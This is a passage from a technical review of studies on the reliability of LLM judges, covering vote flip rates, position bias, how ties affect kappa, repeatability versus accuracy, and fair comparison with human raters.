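For most rankings, the choice of prompts matters more than the judge's inconsistency. Ayyagari repeatedly resampled the Arena-Hard prompts and checked whether neighbouring models kept their order. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs could not be reliably separated, both before and after averaging out the variation between runs. Adding prompts will therefore usually make a leaderboard more precise than adding reruns will. Reruns are more useful when individual verdicts matter, such as when they are used to train a model or to find answers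 that got worse after an update.

### Fifty votes on 29 close pairs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* shows how many reruns an individual verdict may need. Its author, Abel Yagubyan, collected 29 questions in ten categories, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Both answers were good by design, and when the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored them separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges then compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1, with the answers in random order.

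| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

The mean flip rate for the two judges is 13.6%, which is how often a single vote differs from the majority of 50. Two single votes disagree more often, about 18% of the time averaged over all questions and both judges. Yagubyan's estimate that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun is therefore too low. The 18% figure is close to Yorke's 21.2%, although the two studies used different temperatures and combined answer orders differently.

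Yagubyan also describes the flips as about 14 incorrect outcomes in every 100 questions. The study has no human labels, so a vote against the majority is inconsistent but not necessarily incorrect.

Because the order of the answers was random, position bias also contributes to the flip rate. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% in this test. Separate flip rates for the two orders would distinguish position bias from random variation, but the study doesn't report them.

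At temperature 0, with ten votes per question, the mean flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The description of the test suggests that the order of the answers was still random. If so, position bias would have remained, and most of GPT-4o-mini's flips at temperature 1 must have come from sampling. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers, but some could come from position bias, especially on the one question where GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 50%.

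The study's evidence of position bias is unclear because it defines "A" in two ways. It reports that A won the majority on 21 of 29 questions when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In one place it defines A as the answer shown first, but elsewhere A is GPT-4o-mini's answer. Under the second definition, the 21 wins would suggest that the judge favoured answers from its own model, or that those answers were better, and would not be evidence of position bias.

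Prompt wording mattered here as well. Yagubyan reworded the prompt for ten questions without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. The new prompt also told the judge to think step by step and generally made verdicts less consistent, much as explanations did in Yorke's study. Each majority came from only 20 votes, so some of the changes on evenly split questions may be due to chance.

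### How many votes a verdict needs

To find out how many votes are enough, Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 votes on each question and checked how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time. Three votes were enough to reach about 90% agreement, and 11 to reach 95%.

These figures are averages over questions that differ greatly. On the 14 questions with a flip rate below 10%, three votes were enough to reach 95%. On the other 15 questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 votes were not enough to reach 95%. The binomial formula explains this difference, and the table uses it to give the number of votes needed for a 95% chance of finding the majority verdict, assuming the judge chooses between two outcomes and its votes are independent.

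| Flip rate on the question | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 |
| 20% | 7 |
| 30% | 15 |
| 40% | about 65 |
| 46% | about 420 |

GPT-4o-mini's votes split 27 to 23 on each of two questions, a flip rate of 46%. When a split is this close, another 50 votes could easily produce a different majority, so the 50-vote majority is a poor reference. It makes more sense to record that the judge has no clear preference than to pay for hundreds of votes.

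Yagubyan suggests starting with five to ten votes per question and adding more only where those votes disagree. This saves money because most questions are stable, but a small first round will miss some that aren't. If the judge splits 60 to 40 on a question, five votes will still all agree about 9% of the time. Yorke's results suggest that rerunning the prompts where the judge saw a tie or only a slight difference is another way to find the unstable cases.

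Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns for published leaderboards, even at temperature 0. But a judge can give identical verdicts at temperature 0 even when it barely favors one answer, as Schroeder and Wood-Doughty warned. In the test with Feynman's birthplace, 992 of 1,000 outputs took the same branch, although the model must have given the two continuations almost equal probability, since rounding could not otherwise have changed the output.

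## An audit of 21 judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks. They compared each judge's verdicts with the benchmarks' labels, reran 17 of the judges on the same items, and tested how the order of the answers affected the verdicts. One of the judges whose verdicts changed least between runs was also among the least accurate.

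The models range from Mixtral 8x22B, released in 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They come from ten developers, although Norman and colleagues count nine. Every judge compared two answers at a time at temperature 0. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable, or limited it to 128 tokens where they could not. The same models may behave differently with reasoning on.

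### Three kinds of label

| Benchmark | Pairs | Label | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | one answer is better, or a tie | human votes |
| JudgeBench | 350 | one answer is correct, the other is wrong | automatic checks |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | one answer is chosen, the other rejected | a mix of earlier datasets and benchmarks |

Only MT-Bench consists entirely of human preferences. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* so that its labels would not depend on taste. They took hard questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. A program checked which answers were correct, and a second model confirmed the result. The 350 answer pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42).

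Both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from the same model, so a judge can't easily tell them apart by style. Tan and colleagues point out that this may make the benchmark harder for GPT-4o than for other judges. A kappa on JudgeBench measures how often a judge is right, not how often it agrees with people.

The standard program for loading RewardBench always shows the chosen answer first, so the correct label is "A" on every item. A judge's raw agreement and chance agreement then both equal the share of items on which it picks "A", so kappa is 0 for every judge. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a raw agreement of 100%. To correct this, Norman and colleagues randomized the order, and the kappas rose to between 0.62 and 0.90.

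### How the rankings shift

On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. On JudgeBench, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. The table shows eight of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.90 (1) |
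| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.88 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.49 (3) | 0.55 (13) | 0.83 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.77 (17) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 (8) | 0.31 (18) | 0.75 (18) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.83 (10) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 (18) | 0.29 (19) | 0.62 (21) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.38 (21) | 0.37 (16) | 0.80 (15) |

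Llama 3.3 70B falls 15 places from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rises 12. (The main text of the audit gives 14 and 11, apparently from a ranking without Claude Sonnet 4.) MT-Bench's ranking of the 21 judges has a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with each of the other two benchmarks' rankings, which correlate with each other at 0.89.

One reason is that the MT-Bench kappas are close together, with Llama in 5th place only 0.035 above Minimax in 17th. By the standard-error formula used earlier for LiveMCP-101, the 95% margin of error on each MT-Bench kappa is about 0.03, so much of the order in the middle of the table could be due to chance. Norman and colleagues give no intervals because they treat each figure as exact for the full benchmark. On JudgeBench the margin is wider, at about 0.08, but Llama and Minimax differ by 0.43.

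The other reason is that the benchmarks test different abilities. A judge can share people's taste in chat answers but be unable to find the error in a mathematical argument. This seems true of Llama, so a developer who chose it for its MT-Bench score would get a poor checker of facts or code.

### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

For every judge on MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. They describe the three labels as balanced, which puts chance agreement at about one third, and say that raw agreement of 80% to 85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

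The arithmetic is wrong. With a chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement corrects to (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.78, and 80% corrects to 0.70. Chance agreement would have to be 71% for 85% to become 0.48, which is impossible here because chance agreement can't exceed the share of items with the most common human label.

Another explanation, suggested by the appendices, is that the raw agreement and kappa figures probably describe different sets of items. Raw agreement excludes ties, as do the headline figures of Zheng and colleagues. Norman and colleagues calculate kappa with the standard formula and don't state which items it covers, but they list three labels for MT-Bench, including ties.

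*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides data to check this. In its 1,199 MT-Bench comparisons, people preferred one answer in 432 cases and the other in 410, and called 357 (30%) a tie. Its 21 LLM judges, mostly different models from those in the audit, called a tie only 6.7% of the time.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 such comparisons, people call 300 ties and a judge calls 67 ties. When the judge and the person both pick a winner, they pick the same one 85% of the time.

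| Items counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 0.70 |
| With ties, if all the judge's ties are ties for people too | 66% | 0.48 |
| With ties, if the judge's ties are unrelated to people's | 58% | 0.35 |

The seven judges with a raw agreement of 84% or 85% had kappas from 0.44 to 0.51, close to the value in the middle row. A judge that calls more ties than average could score higher. Counting the ties lowers raw agreement from 85% to 66%, so the treatment of ties accounts for about half of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, and correcting for chance accounts for the rest.

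The other two benchmarks, whose labels include no ties, support this explanation. With two balanced labels, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Claude Sonnet 4's raw agreement of 81.7% on JudgeBench should therefore give a kappa of 0.634, and the reported value is 0.633. Its 94.4% on RewardBench should give 0.888, and the reported value is 0.886. The formula doesn't match the reported kappa on MT-Bench, where people did call ties.

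Norman and colleagues also note that the average gap shrinks from 39 points on MT-Bench to about 24 on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, and attribute this to the change from three labels to two. But that change should have widened the gap, because chance agreement is higher with two balanced labels than with three. At 85% raw agreement, correcting for chance subtracts about 8 points with three balanced labels and 15 with two.

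The low kappas on MT-Bench therefore mostly reflect judges picking a winner where people see none, and don't mean that most of the 85% was luck. For GPT-4 in 2023, the rough kappas were almost the same, at 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Missed ties do little harm to a ranking if the judge's choices on those items favour neither model, but they are a serious fault if a developer wants to know whether an update made any difference.

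Leaving ties out of raw agreement also makes the test easier, because it removes many of the difficult comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that people call ties most often when two models are close in quality. In the Chatbot Arena data, the median tie rate was 21% for pairs of models that people preferred almost equally.

### Two measures of position bias

The simplest measure of position bias is the swap rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers switch positions. Another is the net bias, or how far the judge favours one position overall. Norman and colleagues define it as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favour the answer in one fixed position.

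The two are related. Let f be the share of pairs on which the first answer wins in both orders, and s the share on which the second answer wins in both orders. If there are no ties,

swap rate = f + s

net bias = |f − s| / 2

A judge with an f of 19% and an s of 0 has a swap rate of 19% and a net bias of 0.095. If it instead favours the first answer on 9.5% of pairs and the second on another 9.5%, its swap rate is still 19% but its net bias is 0. Kimi K2.5 is close to this second case in how evenly its preferences balance, with a net bias of 0.004 on MT-Bench and a swap rate of 9.5%.

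*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeated several political science studies with a language model, shows that a model can have similar swap rates in two studies but lean towards one position in only one of them. The model leaned towards the statement listed second in the study where its swap rate was 8.8%, but had almost no lean in the one where the rate was 8.5%. It chose the same winner 98.6% of the time when 493 requests were repeated in the same order, so random variation explains only a small part of the changes.

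The net biases in the audit do not fit the definition. Without ties, net bias can be at most half the swap rate. Qwen 3 8B has a swap rate of 18.9%, which would allow a net bias of at most 0.095, but its reported net bias is 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a swap rate of 12.2%, which would allow at most 0.061, but its reported net bias is 0.125. Perhaps the researchers did not halve the difference, or perhaps ties affected the calculation. Both maximums are below the 0.10 that Norman and colleagues treat as severe. The two judges' swap rates are better evidence that order affects them.

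The choice of test pairs strongly affects how consistent a judge appears. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small models gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of 1,120 pairs. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that GPT-4 was more likely to contradict itself after the order of the two answers was swapped when it had given them similar scores.

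Identical answers, however, are a poor test of bias, because a judge can notice that two texts are the same without comparing their quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes 50 pairs of identical answers because an unbiased judge should call a tie on them. But the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 always called a tie on identical answers, even though they strongly favoured one position when the answers were merely similar.

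Much of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, the share of pairs on which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%, and the share on which it favoured the second rose from 0% to 28.7%. GPT-4's results hardly changed.

The audit can't show whether built-in reasoning reduces position bias, because Norman and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of the three reasoning models they tested. They had predicted low bias for all three but found it only in Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning had fewer extreme cases of position bias, so turning reasoning on could reduce or increase the bias.

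The audit also found almost no bias towards longer answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges on MT-Bench. This measure doesn't control for quality, and Norman and colleagues warn that another rubric might give a different result.

### How a repeatable judge can be wrong

To measure self-agreement, Norman and colleagues ran each judge three to five times per item with caching off, so that the provider could not return stored answers. Average self-agreement was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.935 on MT-Bench. It was far steadier in Ayyagari's tests, where caching was on, which fits the suspicion that stored answers explain part of Ayyagari's result.

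The appendix calls these figures Krippendorff's alpha, but they appear to be raw agreement between pairs of runs. When three runs split two to one, the share of pairs that disagree is twice the flip rate. Minimax M2.7 has a flip rate of 5.7% and a self-agreement of 0.888, which is 0.112 below 1, almost exactly twice the flip rate. An alpha would be further below 1, because it divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance. Corrected for chance, the averages would be roughly 0.9 on MT-Bench and 0.8 on JudgeBench.

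| Judge | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Swap rate, MT-Bench | Self-agreement, JudgeBench | Swap rate, JudgeBench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.915 | 21.9% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.974 | 2.2% | 95.6% |
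| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.878 | 15.6% | 86.8% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement on both benchmarks. Two runs on the same MT-Bench pair disagreed less than 1% of the time, but swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 19% of pairs. On JudgeBench, it was right only 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Minimax M2.7 was much more accurate, though its verdicts were much less repeatable.

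A model that Cai and colleagues use to separate position bias from preference helps to explain how this happens. It adds a constant push towards one position to the judge's opinion of the answers. If q is how much the judge prefers answer X to answer Y, and b is its lean towards whichever comes first, then

log-odds of choosing X = q + b if X comes first, and q − b if X comes second

Suppose q is 0.3 and b is 0.5. The judge has a 69% probability of choosing X when X comes first, and 45% when X comes second. Temperature 0 hides how weak these preferences are, because the judge then always picks the answer that comes first. Its verdict is perfectly repeatable as long as the order stays the same.

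Order dependence also limits accuracy. When one answer is correct and the verdict changes with the order, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. Qwen is therefore right half the time on the 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs where its verdict depends on order. To reach 64.5% overall, it must be right on about 73% of the rest, so it is right in both orders on about 46% of all pairs. That would be its score under the rule Tan and colleagues use for JudgeBench, which counts only consistent verdicts as correct.

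Across the 17 judges, self-agreement on JudgeBench has a correlation of only 0.32 with kappa. Without Qwen it would be about 0.6, so steadier judges do tend to be more accurate, but one exception is enough to make self-agreement an unreliable guide to accuracy. The swap rate has a correlation of −0.89 with kappa, partly because a judge can't be right in both orders when its verdicts conflict. A high swap rate is therefore a useful warning even when there are no labels.

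### Two local judges and nine annotators

Position is only one source of repeatable error. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Aakash Kumar Tiwari tested two small judges that score one answer at a time, so there was no answer order to swap. GPT-2, an old and very small model, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people and the two judges scored every response from 0 to 100. The judges ran on a local machine and scored each response three times.

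| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount by which the judge scored too high | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

As shown earlier, the nine annotators agreed too closely for noise in their ratings to explain these results. Random variation between the judges' runs can't explain them either. Llama's three scores for a response had an average standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with an average error of 27.7, so averaging more runs would barely reduce the error.

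Much of Llama's error is leniency, which a developer could reduce by subtracting a constant from every score. That would not change the low correlation, which shows that Llama also ranks the responses differently from people. Llama's correlation with people was 0.59 on factual questions but 0.03 on mathematics, where Qwen2.5 reached 0.51. These figures are imprecise because each subject had only 60 responses.

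The two judges' scores correlated more with each other (0.53) than with human ratings. A developer who checked one judge against the other would have found moderate agreement on scores that people did not share.

Llama was more consistent than the other judge, but its scores were further from the human ones. Two judges are too few to establish a pattern, and the confidence intervals for their correlations with human scores overlap widely, although those for their average errors do not. Tiwari does not report the temperature, so some of the consistency may come from a low setting, which reduces random variation. Both judges are small models from 2024, and the GPT-2 responses they scored are very different from what developers evaluate today. The study shows that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still agree poorly with people, but not how common this is among current judges.

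### Five validation steps

Norman and colleagues propose five checks before anyone puts a judge to use:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the net position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
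5. If self-agreement is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The advice to correct for chance is sound, but the audit's MT-Bench results show that correction alone isn't enough. A report of agreement should give kappa and raw agreement for the same items, and state how many ties the human raters and the judge each called. Self-agreement should be corrected for chance too, and the audit's figures for it appear to be uncorrected.

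Testing both orders is probably the most valuable of the five steps, but net bias should not be reported alone, because a judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can have a net bias of zero. The limit of 0.10 is also generous. By the audit's definition, a judge could pass even if the order determined its verdict on almost 20% of pairs, always in favour of the same position. A limit on the swap rate would catch both kinds of judge, and it should apply regardless of self-agreement.

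Three runs are enough to show that a judge is inconsistent, but they should use the same settings the judge will run with in practice. A developer who plans to sample at a higher temperature learns little from reruns at temperature 0.

The shifts in ranking are a good reason to use two kinds of benchmark, and also a reason not to rely on public benchmarks alone. A judge that moves 15 places between two public benchmarks could move again on a developer's own material. A few hundred labelled examples from the real task would be more informative, provided the developer reports a confidence interval.

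*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also recommends recording two things the five steps don't cover: whether the evaluation software could read each verdict, and what it did when it could not. If the software silently counts unreadable outputs as ties, for instance, it will lower a judge's agreement with people for reasons unrelated to how the judge rated the answers.

Swapping the order of the answers and rerunning the judge both require extra model calls but no new labels. For a developer who can do only one extra run, swapping is the better choice, because a plain rerun of Qwen 3 8B would have revealed almost no problems.

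## How disagreement among the human raters changes the comparison

An LLM judge's agreement with human raters means little without a human baseline, because raters often disagree about the same items. Researchers calculate that baseline in different ways, and the judge can look better or worse than a person depending on which method they use.

### Judges that agree with people more than people do

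Han and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, tested whether a judge could pass as one of the human raters. Three trained experts scored each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, giving 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.801. For each of the 54 judges, the researchers then calculated

z = (judge's mean kappa with the three experts − experts' mean kappa with one another) / standard deviation of the experts' three kappas

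They called a judge "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z was above 1. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent. The table shows those four and some of the others.

| Judge | Mean kappa with experts | z |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.812 | 1.34 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.811 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 | 0.90 |
| Bagel 34B | 0.804 | 1.01 |
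| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.780 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.753 | −0.96 |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.720 | −1.85 |

The weak point of the test is the standard deviation, which is very imprecise because it is estimated from only three values, one for each pair among the three experts. Even if these values were independent, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about half to six times the estimate. They are not independent, since each expert belongs to two pairs.

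The human-like range also depends on how close the three kappas are to each other. If they were 0.75, 0.78 and 0.81, the range would run from 0.756 to 0.804. If they were 0.77, 0.78 and 0.79, it would run from 0.772 to 0.788. A judge with a kappa of 0.80 would be classed as human-like in the first case and super-consistent in the second, even if it gave the same scores in both.

The published z-scores don't follow the formula either. With a human mean of 0.801, GPT-4.1 should have a negative z-score. The published scores change sign at a kappa of about 0.78, so they were apparently calculated with that as the human mean. Bagel 34B also has a higher z-score than GPT-4.5 despite its lower kappa, which is impossible if the same mean and standard deviation are used for every judge. Han and colleagues write that the human average varies with the judge in the group, but their formula for that average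 includes only pairs of humans.

The division into two groups is therefore not very meaningful. The data do support the conclusion that about half of the judges agreed with an expert roughly as well as another expert did. Mixtral's lead of 0.012 over the human baseline could be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error on a single kappa is about 0.03 with this many answers.

"Super-consistent" is also a misleading name, because nobody reran the judges to check whether they agreed with themselves. Han and colleagues offer two explanations for the high kappas. These judges may identify correct answers more reliably than a single expert can, or they may ignore subtleties that divide the experts.

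A simpler explanation is that the judges make fewer random errors. By the limit for noisy human labels derived earlier, a judge that shared the experts' common standard and made no random errors would have a kappa of √0.801, or 0.89, with a single expert. A judge can therefore exceed 0.80 even if its standard differs somewhat from the experts'. *ACORN* (2024), a study of ratings of commonsense explanations, similarly interprets a rise in the whole panel's agreement when a model replaces a random human rater as a sign that the model fits in with the raters but leans towards the majority.

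The judges had another advantage because each judge's score was the average of two verdicts, with the answer and the reference in a different order each time, while each expert gave one score. Averaging cancels some random error and some of the effect of order. If a single verdict has a reliability of 0.80, the average of two has 0.89, and the limit on agreement with one expert rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

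But averaging can also lower a judge's measured agreement. It produces scores of 0.25 and 0.75, which the experts could not give, and Han and colleagues don't explain how they treated these scores when calculating kappa. If they treated them as separate categories, every such score counted as a disagreement with the experts. Using the verdict from one prompt would have avoided both problems.

### Pooled labels and single raters

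Many studies, including MM-ToolSandBox, compare the judge with a pooled human label but compare human raters only with one another. This favours the judge, because pooling removes much of the noise from the label.

Suppose the human raters and the LLM judge each give the right pass-or-fail label 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two human raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. The majority of three human raters is right 89.6% of the time, so the judge agrees with it on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 73.8% of items.

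| Comparison | Raw agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 68.0% |
| The judge with the majority of three people | 73.8% |
| A fourth person with the majority of the same three | 73.8% |

The judge seems almost six points better than the human raters, although it is no better than any of them. Comparing it with a fourth person removes this apparent advantage. Researchers can do this without recruiting anyone by holding out each existing rater in turn and comparing that rater with the pooled label of the others.

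In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), five people labeled 30 responses for historical revisionism. The majority vote of the LLM judges agreed with the human majority at 0.724 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient, while individual people agreed with one another at 0.560. The researchers conclude that the judges are at least as consistent as people, but the comparison is uneven because the first figure is for majority votes and the second is for individuals. If AC1 behaves roughly like a reliability coefficient, the majorities of two separate panels of five people would agree at about 0.86, well above the judges' 0.724.

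*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable model behaviour, avoids the problem by using individual annotators' labels to measure both judge-human and human-human agreement. Two people labelled each of 90 responses. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and single annotators, and 0.76 between pairs of annotators.

### Holding out one human at a time

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied the held-out comparison to three existing datasets from software engineering:

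- 1,163 summaries of code in Java or Python, each rated by three people for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency
- 400 commit messages (short notes that describe a change to a program), each rated by six people for how well it explains what changed and why
- 124 pieces of Java code, each rated by nine students for readability

For each dataset, He and colleagues used the judge that had done best among the several the original researchers tested. This was GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They also ran three newer models with the same prompts. The pooled label is the median human score, and all figures below are Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores.

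| Criterion | People with one another | Held-out person with the rest | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
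| Fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

In the usual comparison, the original judge scores higher than people in two rows, on why a commit was made (0.75 against 0.69) and on readability (0.28 against 0.23). A held-out person does better than the judge in both rows, though the difference on readability is not statistically significant. The held-out person also does better in the other seven rows, by 0.11 to 0.30.

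The correction is incomplete when there are few raters. With three raters, the held-out person is compared with the median of only two others, which is hardly less noisy than a single score, while the judge is compared with the median of all three. This still favours the judge, so GPT-4-turbo's true shortfall on the summaries is probably larger than the table suggests. He and colleagues also compared raters one to one, without pooling their scores. The judges were again behind in all nine rows, and the confidence interval for the gap included zero only for readability.

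Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were significantly below the held-out person in every row. Opus beat the original judge in four of the nine rows, and the other two models did so in two each. The original judges had an advantage because they were the best of several on the same data, so part of their lead may have been luck. Even so, the much more capable models surprisingly did not agree with these raters more closely than the original judges did.

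Some of the lowest alphas may come from stricter scoring rather than poor ranking, as with the fluency scores in SummEval. All three raters gave the same conciseness score to 64% of the Java summaries.

He et al. found one possible exception to the pattern. CodeVisionary, a method in which several agents score an item separately and then negotiate, reached 0.52 on readability, compared with 0.40 for a held-out person. Its lead was statistically significant when both were compared with the median of the same eight raters. Because CodeVisionary's score pools several judgments, a fairer comparison would be with a small group of people who had discussed the code.

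### Why judges seem to do best on disputed items

Some researchers group the items by how much the human raters disagreed and analyze each group separately. Judges often appear to do better than people on the most disputed items. All three raters gave different content adequacy scores to 23 of the Java summaries and 68 of the Python ones. On these summaries, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the pooled label was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. A held-out person's alpha was close to zero, so the judge led by 0.43 in both languages even with the held-out baseline.

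The way researchers choose items can create such a lead. Suppose several people would usually give a summary a 3 but sometimes score it a point too high or too low. If a researcher selects only summaries that one rater scored 2 and another scored 4, those two raters will seem unable to agree. Any other rater will usually give a 3, which is the median of their two scores.

To test this, He and colleagues held out one rater, used the disagreement between the other two to pick the disputed summaries, and then calculated the held-out rater's lead as if that rater were the judge. The table compares this lead with GPT-4-turbo's on the same summaries.

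| Lead over the two raters who defined the disputed items | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out person | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GPT-4-turbo's lead on disputed summaries is not evidence of better judgment, because a person gains even more from the selection than the model does. For the same reason, the newer models' apparent success on the same Python summaries, with alphas of 0.27 to 0.40, is not such evidence either.

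Both problems occur together on commit messages. Six raters scored how well each message explained why the change was made, and on half of the messages their scores differed by at least two points. On these disputed messages, GPT-4's alpha with the pooled label was 0.63, and people's alpha with one another was 0.40. A held-out person reached 0.57, which reduces GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to 0.06. When He et al. used three of the raters to pick the disputed messages and the other three to measure agreement, the lead fell to 0.03.

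Researchers can also keep all the items in one score and give the disputed ones less weight. He and colleagues propose a measure called Human-Ceiling Agreement:

HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H)

For each item, J is the judge's average distance from the individual human scores, and H is the average distance between the human scores. R is the average distance from the human scores for a random scorer based only on how often people use each score. The weight w is R − H, or zero if H is greater than R. A judge that does no better than the random scorer gets 0, and one as close to the humans as they are to one another gets 1.

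On why a commit was made, GPT-4 scored 0.87 and the three newer models scored between 0.75 and 0.80. On the conciseness of Java summaries, the newer models scored between −0.32 and −0.42, so random scores would have been closer to the human ones. Although this measure compares individual scores, a judge can exceed 1 just by giving scores near the middle of the human ones, so a value above 1 doesn't prove better judgment.

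### Three examiners and 26 judges

Human raters can disagree because they apply different standards, as well as because of noise. When their standards differ, a pooled label hides a real dispute. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in Thai bar exam essays in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*.

Three qualified examiners and three main LLM judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) graded the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. All six had the question, a model answer and the official grading rules. The judges agreed with one another more than the examiners did, with a mean pairwise weighted kappa of 0.71 compared with 0.47, and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 compared with 0.36.

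Three answers to one question explain most of the gap.

| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answer 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Disputed answer 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Disputed answer 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
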